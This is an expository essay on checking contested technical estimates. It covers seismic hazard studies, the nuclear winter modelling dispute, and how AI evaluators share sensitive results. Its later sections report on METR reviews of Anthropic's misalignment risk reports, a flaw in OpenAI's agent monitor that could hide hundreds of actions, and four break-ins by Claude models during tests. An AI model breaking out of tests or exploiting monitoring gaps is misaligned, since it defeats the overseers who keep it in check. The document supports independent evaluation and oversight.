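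Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory made such estimates for the NRC, covering 69 nuclear plant sites. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, did the same for most of those sites. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) describes how the two 1989 studies used their experts. Livermore questioned many experts individually, in separate rounds for earthquake sources and ground motion, and combined their answers. EPRI put its source experts into teams, and its own analysts developed and weighted the ground-motion models.

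The two studies' medians generally agreed, but Hanks (1997), in *Imperfect science*, reports that their means at individual sites varied considerably, in several cases by a factor of 100 or more. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose five experts in each study estimate the yearly chance of damaging shaking at one plant, in chances per million:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Median | Mean |
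|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Study B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2,000 | 3 | 402 |

Four of the experts in each study agree exactly, and the medians are the same, but one expert's estimate makes Study B's mean 100 times Study A's.

It is tempting to conclude that the median is the right number and the mean is a mistake. But if h is each expert's estimate and w is the probability that this expert is right, the overall chance of damaging shaking is a weighted mean:

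chance = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅h₅

If the fifth expert in Study B has a one-in-five chance of being right, 402 in a million is the correct answer, and a regulator who used the median would ignore nearly all of the risk. Even if this expert has only a 1% chance of being right, the result is about 23 in a million, eight times the average of the other four estimates. The same reasoning led Ord and colleagues to worry about flawed safety arguments. The two studies needed a way to decide how much weight the extreme view deserved, and counting every expert equally does not provide one.

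The studies' procedures could plausibly explain the pattern. Livermore's method let one person's ground-motion model directly affect the mean, while EPRI's analysts could leave out an unusual model, or give it little weight, before the calculation began. But nobody has shown that this difference explains the whole gap.

### The SSHAC process

In 1993 the NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose seven members wrote the 1997 report. Some sponsors and participants had wanted the committee to resolve the dispute between the two studies. It decided that designing a better method would be more useful, and did no forensic review of what had gone wrong.

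The best-known conclusion of Budnitz and colleagues' report is that hazard results differ because of procedure rather than technical matters. The evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests. Elsewhere, they list differences in inputs as well as procedures among the key reasons for the gap, and they acknowledge that no completely satisfactory explanation had emerged. Running Livermore's source model with EPRI's ground-motion model, and the reverse, at a few of the sites where the results differed most would have shown which part of the calculation contributed more to the gap. Without such a test, the conclusion rests on the judgement of very experienced people.

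The committee's process addresses the problem of the extreme expert. It is meant to establish the range of interpretations that informed specialists could defend, and the weight that each deserves, rather than agreement on one correct model, which the committee thought unlikely to exist. The process separates three roles that experts tend to confuse. A proponent argues for a particular model, an evaluator judges all the competing models, and an integrator combines the evaluations into a picture of what the whole technical community knows. The same person may play different roles at different stages, but someone who came to promote a model must later assess it alongside its rivals.

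Studies can follow the process at four levels of effort. At the lower three, an integrator does the evaluation after consulting the literature or other experts. At level 4, a panel of experts makes formal evaluations, and a facilitator leads the panel and integrates its views. The NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012) describes three workshops for levels 3 and 4. The first covers the important issues and the available data, the second covers competing interpretations, and in the third, the experts see how their provisional choices affect the calculated hazard. Peer reviewers follow the work from early on, when the team can still act on their criticism.

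The third workshop is probably the most useful safeguard. If the fifth expert in Study B learns that their estimate has raised the mean a hundredfold, they can check whether they intended that figure, and the other experts can ask what supports it. If the expert keeps the extreme estimate but it still seems to misrepresent what specialists think, the integrator may give it less weight.

The committee wanted results to stay stable for five to ten years unless important new evidence appeared. Stability helps regulators, but a stable result can still be wrong. A physicist who had insisted before the Castle Bravo test that lithium-7 would react would have been an outlier, and a process that weights opinions by their standing among specialists might have discounted that correct view. The process guards against this only to the extent that evaluators judge models by their evidence rather than their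 popularity.

### One source model for everyone

In 2012 the Department of Energy, EPRI and the NRC published a joint source model for the central and eastern United States, developed at level 3. In the 1980s the regulator and the industry had each produced their own model.

In 2015 EPRI published corrections to the joint model's estimates of the largest possible earthquake in eight of its zones, as Chandrasekhar, Montaldo Falero and Youngs (2026) recount in *Updated Mmax Distributions for Seismic Hazard Analyses of Nuclear Facilities*. These estimates matter most for very rare, very strong shaking, the main concern of nuclear safety studies. Any analysis that had used the original estimates for those zones would have contained the same error. Continuous peer review had not prevented it, and re-implementing the model would have been a better way to look for this kind of error.

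Chandrasekhar and colleagues also tested how well the model's assumptions still held. Its earthquake catalogue ended in 2008, so they added later earthquakes and recalculated the maximum magnitudes. Many of the estimates fell slightly, and the hazard of rare, strong shaking generally fell a little at three example sites. This suggests that the model is stable, as the committee had hoped, but the test kept the same basic method, so it could not reveal a flaw in that method.

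The best independent check came from the US Geological Survey (USGS), which maintains its own national hazard model. In *Uncertainties in Seismic Hazard Assessment* (2018), Petersen, Boyd and colleagues compared results from that model at 73 sites with the NRC's calculations, which used the joint source model. Each agency first ran its complete model. Both then repeated the calculation with the same ground-motion model, so any remaining difference had to come from the earthquake sources or the software.

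The USGS estimates were commonly more than 20% higher than the NRC's. At Maryville, Tennessee, they were 70–100% higher, and the gap stayed about the same when both used the shared ground-motion model, which suggests that the difference comes from the earthquake sources. Petersen and colleagues attribute it to small background earthquakes, which the USGS counted from magnitude 4.7 and the NRC from 5.0. Earthquakes typically become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so lowering the cut-off by 0.3 roughly doubles their number (10^0.3 ≈ 2). That increase is about as large as the gap at Maryville, but the extra earthquakes are weak and should matter less for strong shaking. Running both models with a cut-off of 5.0 would test the explanation, and the agencies listed this among their next steps.

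At Denver, the USGS estimates were 63–130% higher because they include earthquakes further west that the joint model leaves out. The joint model's sources stop at 105° west, roughly where Denver is. As with the unspecified length of pipe in the ammonia study, the difference did not come from a disagreement about the science.

Petersen and colleagues describe the USGS figures as consistently higher, but their table has exceptions. At a site in central Illinois, the USGS estimate for shaking expected about once in 10,000 years was 49% lower than the other model's. Percentages can also exaggerate a disagreement. Around Minneapolis, where earthquakes are very rare, a large percentage gap is a tiny difference in shaking. At Elgin, Oklahoma, where a known fault dominates the hazard, the two models agreed within 20% on strong shaking.

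The joint model has clear advantages. Two plants in the same region use the same earthquake sources, so their estimates differ because of their sites and not because they hired different consultants. The industry and its regulator no longer have to defend rival source models, although Petersen and colleagues note that the NRC's staff and the industry have continued to disagree over particular applications.

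Relying on a single joint model removes a warning sign. In 1989 the gap between two studies showed that something important was unsettled, but a single model can be just as uncertain without any gap to reveal it. The USGS model partly replaces the lost check, and the NRC uses USGS calculations to validate those in licence applications. But USGS staff also led the early work on the database of recorded shaking behind a newer set of ground-motion models for nuclear plants, so the two sides increasingly share data. The joint model is still the better basis for regulation, provided that someone maintains a separate source model and re-implements the joint one from its documentation.

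### Smoke from a war with 100 small weapons

When a city burns, some of its smoke is soot, or black carbon, which absorbs sunlight. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years and shade the ground. If a nuclear war put enough soot there, the resulting cold could ruin harvests in countries far from the fighting, a possibility scientists call nuclear winter.

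The modern dispute concerns a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 weapons over cities, each weapon with a yield of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. In 2007 Owen Toon, Alan Robock and their colleagues estimated how much would burn and how the soot would affect the climate. In 2014 Michael Mills and colleagues repeated the climate calculation with a newer model. Both groups found severe cooling. Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated the fires themselves at Los Alamos National Laboratory and found no nuclear winter. Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, got either outcome in their simulations at Livermore, depending on how much fuel burned.

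The table gives the fuel load in grams of burnable material per square centimetre of ground. Much of the detail comes from *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020), which compares the Mills and Los Alamos studies.

| Study | Fuel load | Soot reaching the stratosphere | Global cooling | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robock and Toon, 2007 | About 13 to 95 in the 50 leading targets | Most of 5 million tonnes | About 1.25°C for several years | Still 0.5°C after a decade |
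| Mills, 2014 | As in 2007 | 60–70% of 5 million tonnes within weeks | Coldest average temperatures in 1,000 years | More than two decades |
| Reisner, 2018 | About 1 | A small part of 3.7 million tonnes | Small, mostly in the far north | Up to 5 years |
| Wagman, 2020, low fuel | 1 | None that lasted | None | None |
| Wagman, 2020, high fuel | 16 | Enough to dim sunlight | Present, but of very uncertain size | Sunlight reduced for about 4 years |

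### Where the results part

Mills's and Reisner's groups assumed the same war, and Hess explains that both meant to simulate the worst case, but they interpreted that differently. Mills's group assumed that every bomb starts a firestorm, in which many fires merge into a single column of rising air, as at Hiroshima. Reisner's group chose the more favourable conditions for fire, with no rubble to smother it, and then calculated what kind of fire would follow. Mills's result therefore depends on firestorms, which Reisner's group predicted would not occur.

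When Reisner and colleagues put Mills's soot (5 million tonnes at a height of about 9 to 13 kilometres) into their own climate simulation, they got a climate effect similar to the one in earlier studies. Most of that effect disappeared when they used the soot from their own fire simulation instead. The disagreement therefore comes mainly from different estimates of how much soot the fires make and how high it rises, rather than from the climate calculation.

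This swap is a weaker test of the climate calculation, because both groups used the same climate model. If that model keeps soot in the air too long, both results are affected. Wagman and colleagues used a different model and found that sunlight was reduced for about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work. So there is a second, smaller disagreement about how long the soot lasts, which comparing Mills with Reisner could not have revealed.

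Mills's and Reisner's amounts of soot seem close. Mills's 5 million tonnes is what remains after rain removes 20%, so the fires would have produced 6.25 million, only 1.7 times Reisner's 3.7 million. The height of the soot seems to explain the disagreement. Most of Reisner's soot stayed below 9 kilometres, where, according to Hess, rain removed 78% of it within two months.

The totals are similar partly by accident. Reisner's group started with much less fuel and then assumed that all the carbon in it turned into soot. In 2019 they said, based on measurements of burning vegetation, that this assumption overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100. Dividing by those factors leaves about 0.04 to 0.4 million tonnes, which is 17 to 170 times less than Mills's fires would have produced. The smaller amount of fuel and the higher soot yield had nearly cancelled out, so comparing only the total soot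 would have hidden a large disagreement about the fires. The correction may be too large for a city, where plastics and oil produce sootier smoke than wood does.

### The comment and the reply

Robock, Toon and their colleague Charles Bardeen published a critical comment in 2019. They calculated that the Los Alamos team's target, a suburb of Atlanta, had only 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre in the area the bomb would burn, and 0.91 grams across the whole simulated area. Firestorms in the Second World War needed about 4 grams. They also objected that the simulation used dry, stable air, covered only 40 minutes of burning, and had too much wind for a firestorm.

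In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), Reisner, Koo and colleagues answered the point about fuel with two new runs, which Hess describes. Raising the fuel load from 1 to 4 grams per square centimetre roughly doubled the soot. Raising it to 72, near the top of Toon's range, increased the soot only about sixfold. According to the team, an intense fire uses up the surrounding oxygen faster than fresh air can flow in.

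If the Los Alamos fire model is right, these runs show that fuel accounts for a factor of about six in the amount of soot. Six times 3.7 million tonnes is about 22 million, which the team's own correction would reduce to between 0.2 and 2.2 million, still 3 to 30 times less than in Mills's scenario. On that model, the rest of the gap comes from how completely the fuel burns and how much of it becomes soot.

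In their reply, Reisner and colleagues also accepted that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete and would collapse into rubble that burns poorly. They defended the simulation's short duration by arguing that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere comes from the first, fierce burst of burning. They agreed that the effect of moisture needed more research.

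The two sides even disagree about the wind in the original simulation. The reply gives it as 2.4 metres per second near the ground, below the usual upper limit of 3.6 for a firestorm. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020), whose co-authors include Toon and Bardeen, gives it as 6. A shared file of the simulation's settings could settle this in minutes.

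The reply also weakened the original conclusion. In 2018 the team called significant global cooling from such a war "highly unlikely". In 2019 it wrote that scientists had to fill critical gaps before they could meaningfully assess the probability of nuclear winter. The second statement is easier to defend, because a simulation of one American suburb in dry air can't support a probability for 100 Asian cities.

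### Fuel and moisture together

Water vapour releases heat when it condenses into cloud, and this heat helps lift the smoke. Redfern and colleagues ran 16 simulations of large fires, changing the wind, moisture and stability of the air in turn. Moisture had the most influence, and more of it raised the smoke, while faster wind and more stable air kept it lower. The dry, stable air in Reisner's model would therefore tend to keep the smoke lower.

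The simulated fires resembled forest fires more than burning cities, because the fuel was logging debris at 1.3 grams per square centimetre, the densest the software offered. The simulation also did not let rain remove smoke, so it can't be used to test the Los Alamos team's objection that clouds may wash out as much soot as they lift.

As in the example of the token budget and the manual, swapping one assumption at a time leaves out the important combination, which here is plentiful fuel with moist air. Reisner and colleagues increased the fuel but kept the air dry, and Redfern and colleagues added moisture but kept the fuel low. Wagman and colleagues came closest to testing both. With 16 grams of fuel and moist air, the soot reached the stratosphere. When they switched off the heat from condensation, the height at which soot collected fell from about 15 kilometres to 8. With 1 gram of fuel,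 the soot never rose high enough to affect the global climate.

This is the best evidence on where the results diverge. It suggests that smoke reaches the stratosphere when a lot of fuel burns in moist air, and that less fuel or drier air can prevent this. But Wagman's team set the total soot from 100 fires at 5 million tonnes to match the earlier studies, rather than calculating it independently. Its results therefore test how high the soot rises and how long it stays there, but do not address the disagreement about how much soot a city produces.

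The institutions' interests don't predict their results very well. Robock and Toon had worked on nuclear winter for decades, and Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons. But Livermore designs them too, and the National Nuclear Security Administration sponsored both laboratories' studies. Livermore still found that severe fires would cool the planet.

### The National Academies' review

The US Congress asked for an independent review, and the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. The review committee had access to classified work on the smoke that nuclear fires would produce. It ran no models of its own and did not say which group was right.

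The committee did compare how much scientists know about each step. It judged the ability to simulate the climate system "relatively robust" and said knowledge of fires was much weaker. Researchers have poor data on what cities contain that could burn, and their fire models can't represent rubble, humidity and terrain well enough. They don't know how much soot urban fires emit for a given amount of fuel, and the removal of smoke by rain is a major unknown. The four studies disagree at these same steps.

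The committee also found too little modelling and testing of models. It recommended that US agencies organise model intercomparison projects, in which many teams run the same cases, as climate scientists have done for decades. Separate projects would cover fuel, the spread of fire, emissions, the rise of smoke, the climate and the effects on crops. Each project would find a plausible range for its step, and the next would use agreed values from that range as inputs. According to the National Academies, this keeps the uncertainty in one step from obscuring the differences between models in the next.

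This is the method of swapping inputs on a much larger scale, and it would have helped in 2018. If Reisner's and Wagman's groups had both simulated one agreed fire in one agreed atmosphere, any difference in the height of the smoke would have come from their plume models. Agreed inputs can create shared errors, as a joint earthquake model can. The committee's insistence on a range of values reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. The committee also declined to rank its long list of recommendations, so the agencies must decide what to fund first.

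The committee proposed four baseline war scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. None is the same as the war with 100 small weapons, so new results may not be directly comparable with those of the past two decades. Teams could avoid this by also running the old case once with each new model.

### What needs measurements of real fires

The most useful comparison still missing would be a run of the Los Alamos fire model with a high fuel load, moist air and rain. Hess reported in 2020 that the Los Alamos team was adding cloud formation and more detailed fire chemistry to its software. If the soot in that run reached the stratosphere, the dispute would narrow to what South Asian cities contain and whether it would burn. If it didn't, the two weapons laboratories could compare their plumes kilometre by kilometre to find where they differ.

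Simulations cannot establish how much burnable material there is in Karachi or Mumbai. Toon's group started from population density and data for rich countries, halving the figures for poorer ones. Reisner's group looked at satellite images and concluded that most of the buildings were concrete. Neither method reveals much about the furniture, cladding and stored goods, so Hess recommends surveying buildings on site. Surveys would cost little compared with the supercomputing, and they would improve the estimate of the input that Wagman's whole result depended on.

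Other unknowns need experiments. Burning samples of modern building materials would show how much soot they produce, although scaling the results up to a city is difficult. Tests on rubble could show whether it smothers a fire or smoulders and later flares up. Aircraft could sample the smoke when large fires reach towns, and the National Academies call for such field measurements in cities, suburbs and the areas where houses meet forest.

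Large wildfires provide some evidence about how high smoke rises, and both sides use it. Robock's group points out that smoke from fires in British Columbia reached the stratosphere in 2017. Reisner and colleagues cite large forest fires and volcanic eruptions to support their view that severe cooling is unlikely. The two arguments are compatible, since the Canadian smoke reached the stratosphere but there was too little of it to cool the whole planet.

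History can't supply the missing test either. American air raids burned 461 square kilometres of 69 Japanese cities between February and August 1945. Robock and Zambri (2018) looked for resulting cooling and concluded that the records of smoke, sunlight and temperature were too uncertain to show any. The war in the dispute would burn about 1,300 square kilometres, nearly three times as much, in far less time, so the failure to detect cooling in 1945 doesn't refute the theory. Nobody can burn a modern city as a test, so even after good surveys and experiments, scientists would still have to extrapolate from smaller fires.

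## Sharing results that could cause harm if published

Publishing the wind settings of the Los Alamos fire simulation would help settle that dispute and would endanger nobody. Evaluators of AI models can't always be so open. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon may contain part of the instructions, but a second team can't repeat the test without seeing it. Evaluators can resolve much of this conflict by asking why each part of their work should stay secret, because most reasons for secrecy apply to only some of the parts.

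### Reasons for withholding

| Reason | Questions and answers | Method | Transcripts | Score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It would help an attacker | Withhold | Release an outline, withhold attack techniques | Withhold | Release | Release |
| It would leak into training data | Withhold most | Release | Withhold | Release | Release |
| The law restricts it | Government decides | Government decides | Government decides | Government decides | Government decides |
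| It is a trade secret | Usually release | Withhold some tools and settings | Withhold some | Release, except perhaps for unreleased models | Release |
| It would embarrass its owner | Release | Release | Release | Release | Release |

The strongest reason for secrecy is that publication could help someone cause harm. A set of weapons questions with correct answers can partly serve as a manual, as can a list of prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A score is much less useful to an attacker. It could show which model to use, but an attacker can usually learn that by trying the public models.

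Published test questions can leak into training data, which is a reason to withhold them even when the subject is as harmless as school maths. If the 50 radios from the invented radio test appear online, later models may train on them, which would make the test worthless. Published transcripts also leak the questions because they quote them. The leakage concern no longer applies once evaluators retire a test, though any dangerous questions in it remain dangerous.

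Classification can cover an entire study, including its conclusion, and only the government can lift it. The National Academies' committee on nuclear war read classified work on smoke that readers of its report can't see. Trade secret claims are harder for outsiders to judge, because often only the company making the claim knows what a competitor could learn from the information.

Nobody admits to withholding results out of embarrassment, so people give one of the other reasons instead. The table makes this easier to spot. Leakage can't justify hiding a score, and a trade secret in the test software can't justify hiding that a model crossed a capability threshold. Evaluators should therefore ask for a separate reason for each passage withheld. In the ammonia study, the teams' own reports stayed unpublished partly because they referred to confidential documents, but that justifies blacking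 out only the passages that refer to them.

### What the proposed rules require

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and non-profits. They had found that developers' reports often leave out basic details. OpenAI, for example, tested o3 on a published set of questions about laboratory protocols, but changed them from multiple choice to open-ended. A second team that used the published multiple-choice version would be running an easier test.

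The standard has 28 criteria, which cover the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, comparisons with people, and interpretation. Some are alternatives, so no single test has to meet all 28. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point for meeting the whole requirement. Four of the criteria show how far apart these can be:

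| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The ability tested, the type of attacker and the kind of misuse | Also why the test is a suitable measure, and its main limitations |
| Meaning of the score | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability | Also which scores would show this, why, and whether the evaluators chose them before the test |
| Sample question | One question and answer, with major parts blacked out if necessary | Also whether the sample is typical in difficulty and relevance |
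| Length of the test | How many questions the model answered | Also how many the full test has, and how the evaluators chose among them |

A redacted sample question can still convey a lot. One that McCaslin and colleagues invented hides about 1,000 words of procedure, but readers can still see the question's form, how long a good answer is, and that the question is slightly harder than most in the test.

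A developer loses no points for leaving out something dangerous if it gives the missing detail to an independent body, such as AISI, and prints that body's statement in the report. This is a sensible compromise, but its value depends on the statement. Readers learn almost nothing if the body says only that it received the questions. A statement that it read them all and found them as hard as the report claims is a real check, although it is still a review and not a second test.

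The standard measures only the quality of the reporting. A developer could earn full marks for a badly designed test, as long as readers can tell that from the report. The criteria on interpretation are the most likely to expose embarrassing results. They cover what evidence would have shown the conclusion to be wrong, whether people disagreed about the results, and how much time staff had to interpret them before the model's release.

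ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, favours openness by default. It says evaluators should at least state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limitations and statistical uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. The institute would withhold dangerous data, insights from attacks on a model's safeguards, and test questions that could end up in training data. Evaluators would instead describe how they wrote and checked the withheld questions, and possibly give some invented examples.

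The institute also distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments get more sensitive material under controls, and the developer gets detailed findings so that it can fix weaknesses. This is more practical than choosing only between publishing and withholding. But the post doesn't specify who decides when an evaluator and a developer disagree, and it doesn't address trade secrets, the subject of some of the sharpest disputes so far.

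According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network's members agree that evaluations should in principle be repeatable and that reports should let others replicate the results. They could not agree on what evaluators should withhold when a result concerns a dangerous ability, or on how flexible report templates should be. The Canadian post gives one member's position on withholding but does not specify how much of a test to keep back. Developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so the institute thinks withholding would help much only if it covered a large share of the test. It also warns that rigid templates could encourage gaming. However, a template loose enough for both a multiple-choice quiz and a 20-hour hacking exercise may not make two reports comparable.

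### Whether a reader could repeat the test

Suppose that repairing radios were dangerous and that a developer published a report on the radio test that fully met every applicable criterion. The report would state the threat, the number of radios, the model version and whether its safeguards were off. It would also describe the elicitation, give the score of 21 with a margin of error, and include one radio with the key components blacked out.

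The reader still couldn't re-run the test without the other 49 radios, the simulator and the test software. A re-implementation would also require the same radios, because a new set might be easier or harder. The reader could do an independent derivation with their own tasks, but only if the developer provides the model without its safeguards. With the report alone, the reader can only do a review, and it would be incomplete without transcripts, which were needed in the earlier joint tests to explain why scores differed.

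McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a very detailed report may not allow replication if the model, the software around it or the test is private. Reporting standards are still worth having, because a second team can use them to work out what to ask for. But independent replication also requires someone outside the company to receive the withheld material, which biologists found hard to arrange at short notice in 2012.

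### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments.

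The plan was to give the full text to scientists and health officials who needed it, for example to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, but no system existed for this. Someone would have had to hold the text, decide who qualified, and prevent hundreds of readers in many countries from passing it on. At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, a group of mostly flu experts concluded that it would be better to publish the full papers after a delay than redacted ones quickly.

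Export law made selective sharing even harder. US export controls generally exempt research that anyone can read. A paper restricted to approved readers might lose the exemption, so sending it to a colleague abroad could require a licence, even though publishing it openly would not. The Dutch government was stricter and made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*, which it granted in April.

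At the end of March, the advisory board considered revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The reversal is weak evidence that the original advice was wrong. Between the two votes, the researchers had clarified their papers and the board had heard more about the benefits, yet a third of the voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. The reversal is better evidence that redaction fails without a working channel for delivering the full text. Without one, the board had to choose between keeping the methods from nearly every scientist and giving them to everyone. Evaluators should therefore set up the channel, including any export licences, before they have a result that anyone wants to withhold.

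### A reviewer who sees the withheld material

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how such a channel can work for AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer didn't intend). The argument combines claims about what the models can do covertly, how well aligned they are, and how well the company's safeguards would limit the harm.

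Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the company's internal version of the report, which included material missing from the public one. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

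The withheld material changed their assessment of one part of the argument. Examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

Outsiders still can't see those examples, so they can't judge how weak the monitoring is or whether METR gave the examples too much weight. METR also had limited information, because Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal report. They described their review as relatively lightweight. They could see that the examples Anthropic had chosen were worrying, but they couldn't tell whether it had left out worse ones. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during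 Anthropic's check before publication, although a veto can make reviewers cautious even when nobody uses it.

A second review, in November, involved much more access but also much heavier redaction. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the accompanying research, for which four METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence for this.

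ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His reasons apply to the evidence he withheld but not to the conclusion, which METR published. Still, Anthropic gains commercially from the secrecy and was also the one to judge how dangerous openness would be.

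Ajeya Cotra of METR had objected in September to this kind of reliance on private judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies rarely make precise, verifiable claims about safety, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant who checks a company's books in private applies rules that everyone knows, but a reviewer of AI risk has to use personal judgement. When the evidence is secret, other experts can't find out whether they would judge it differently or improve the method.

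Private review is still much better than none. Access to private material did not stop METR from publishing criticism. In May 2026 it reported that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models automating research (METR, 2026). Preparing material for an outsider can also expose mistakes. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search missed a set of tests with internet access. Staff found that set, and with it the last of the four break-ins by Claude models, while assembling transcripts to send to METR.

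### What reviewers may reveal about redactions

If a reviewer can't publish some of the evidence, readers at least need to know what kind of evidence is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it. METR received Anthropic's unredacted reports for its first reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it received drafts of both the redacted and unredacted versions, so it could judge whether the redactions would mislead readers.

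METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions unless noted otherwise. Every private review could include such a statement without revealing what was redacted.

The terms on which outside evaluators work and publish still vary widely. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of outside evaluator at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, and its access is close to an employee's. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data,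 legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture, and METR may state publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reprints the terms that the evaluator Apollo Research negotiated for its work at OpenAI. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, however, Apollo can report the refusal. Of all these agreements, this one has the best protection against a company hiding embarrassing information.

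### Technical ways to share less

A *restricted data room* lets named reviewers read sensitive files without taking them away. The owner keeps the files on its own machines, controls who enters, and checks any notes before reviewers take them out. OpenAI tried a strict version between July 21 and August 11, 2026, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

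The arrangement worked well as an inspection but badly as a way to publish the results. The researchers found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and has since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, although the researchers have not verified the fixes. The public got only a broad summary, and the researchers could not reveal on their own whether OpenAI had redacted anything.

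Evaluators remember what they read in a data room, and companies worry that they will carry secrets to competitors. Sending files to evaluators instead risks theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying and failing to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that holds four companies' secrets is an attractive target.

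If a trusted body runs both laboratories' tests, neither laboratory has to see the other's questions. Each sends its tasks and test software to the body, which gets the model from the developer, runs the tests and publishes only the scores. METR's assessment of four companies partly followed this arrangement. According to METR's account, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR prepared a private report for each company, and the company then approved the non-public evidence that METR could release.

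Even bare scores can unintentionally reveal results on individual tasks. Suppose the trusted body reports that a model repaired 21 of 50 radios, and then, after one laboratory withdraws a radio, that it repaired 20 of 49. Anyone who knows which radio was withdrawn can work out that the model repaired it. With scores on enough such subsets, a developer could learn its model's result on every task. Before the test, the body should decide which scores it will publish, and it should refuse requests for small variations.

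*Secure hardware* is meant to remove the need for a body that sees everything. Some processors have a protected area whose memory even the machine's owner can't normally read. To use one for a test:

1. The developer and the evaluator both read the test program and agree on what it will reveal.
2. The processor loads the program and signs a digital fingerprint of it. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the program they read and that the signature comes from a genuine processor.
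3. The developer encrypts its model, and the evaluator encrypts its questions, so that only the protected area can unlock them.
4. The program runs the test there and releases only the agreed results, such as the score.

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this approach with AISI and Anthropic, using a small public model and public questions in place of secret ones. The trial showed that the procedure can work, but could not show that it is practical for a leading model, which runs on many processors at once, or for a hacking test that needs a whole simulated network.

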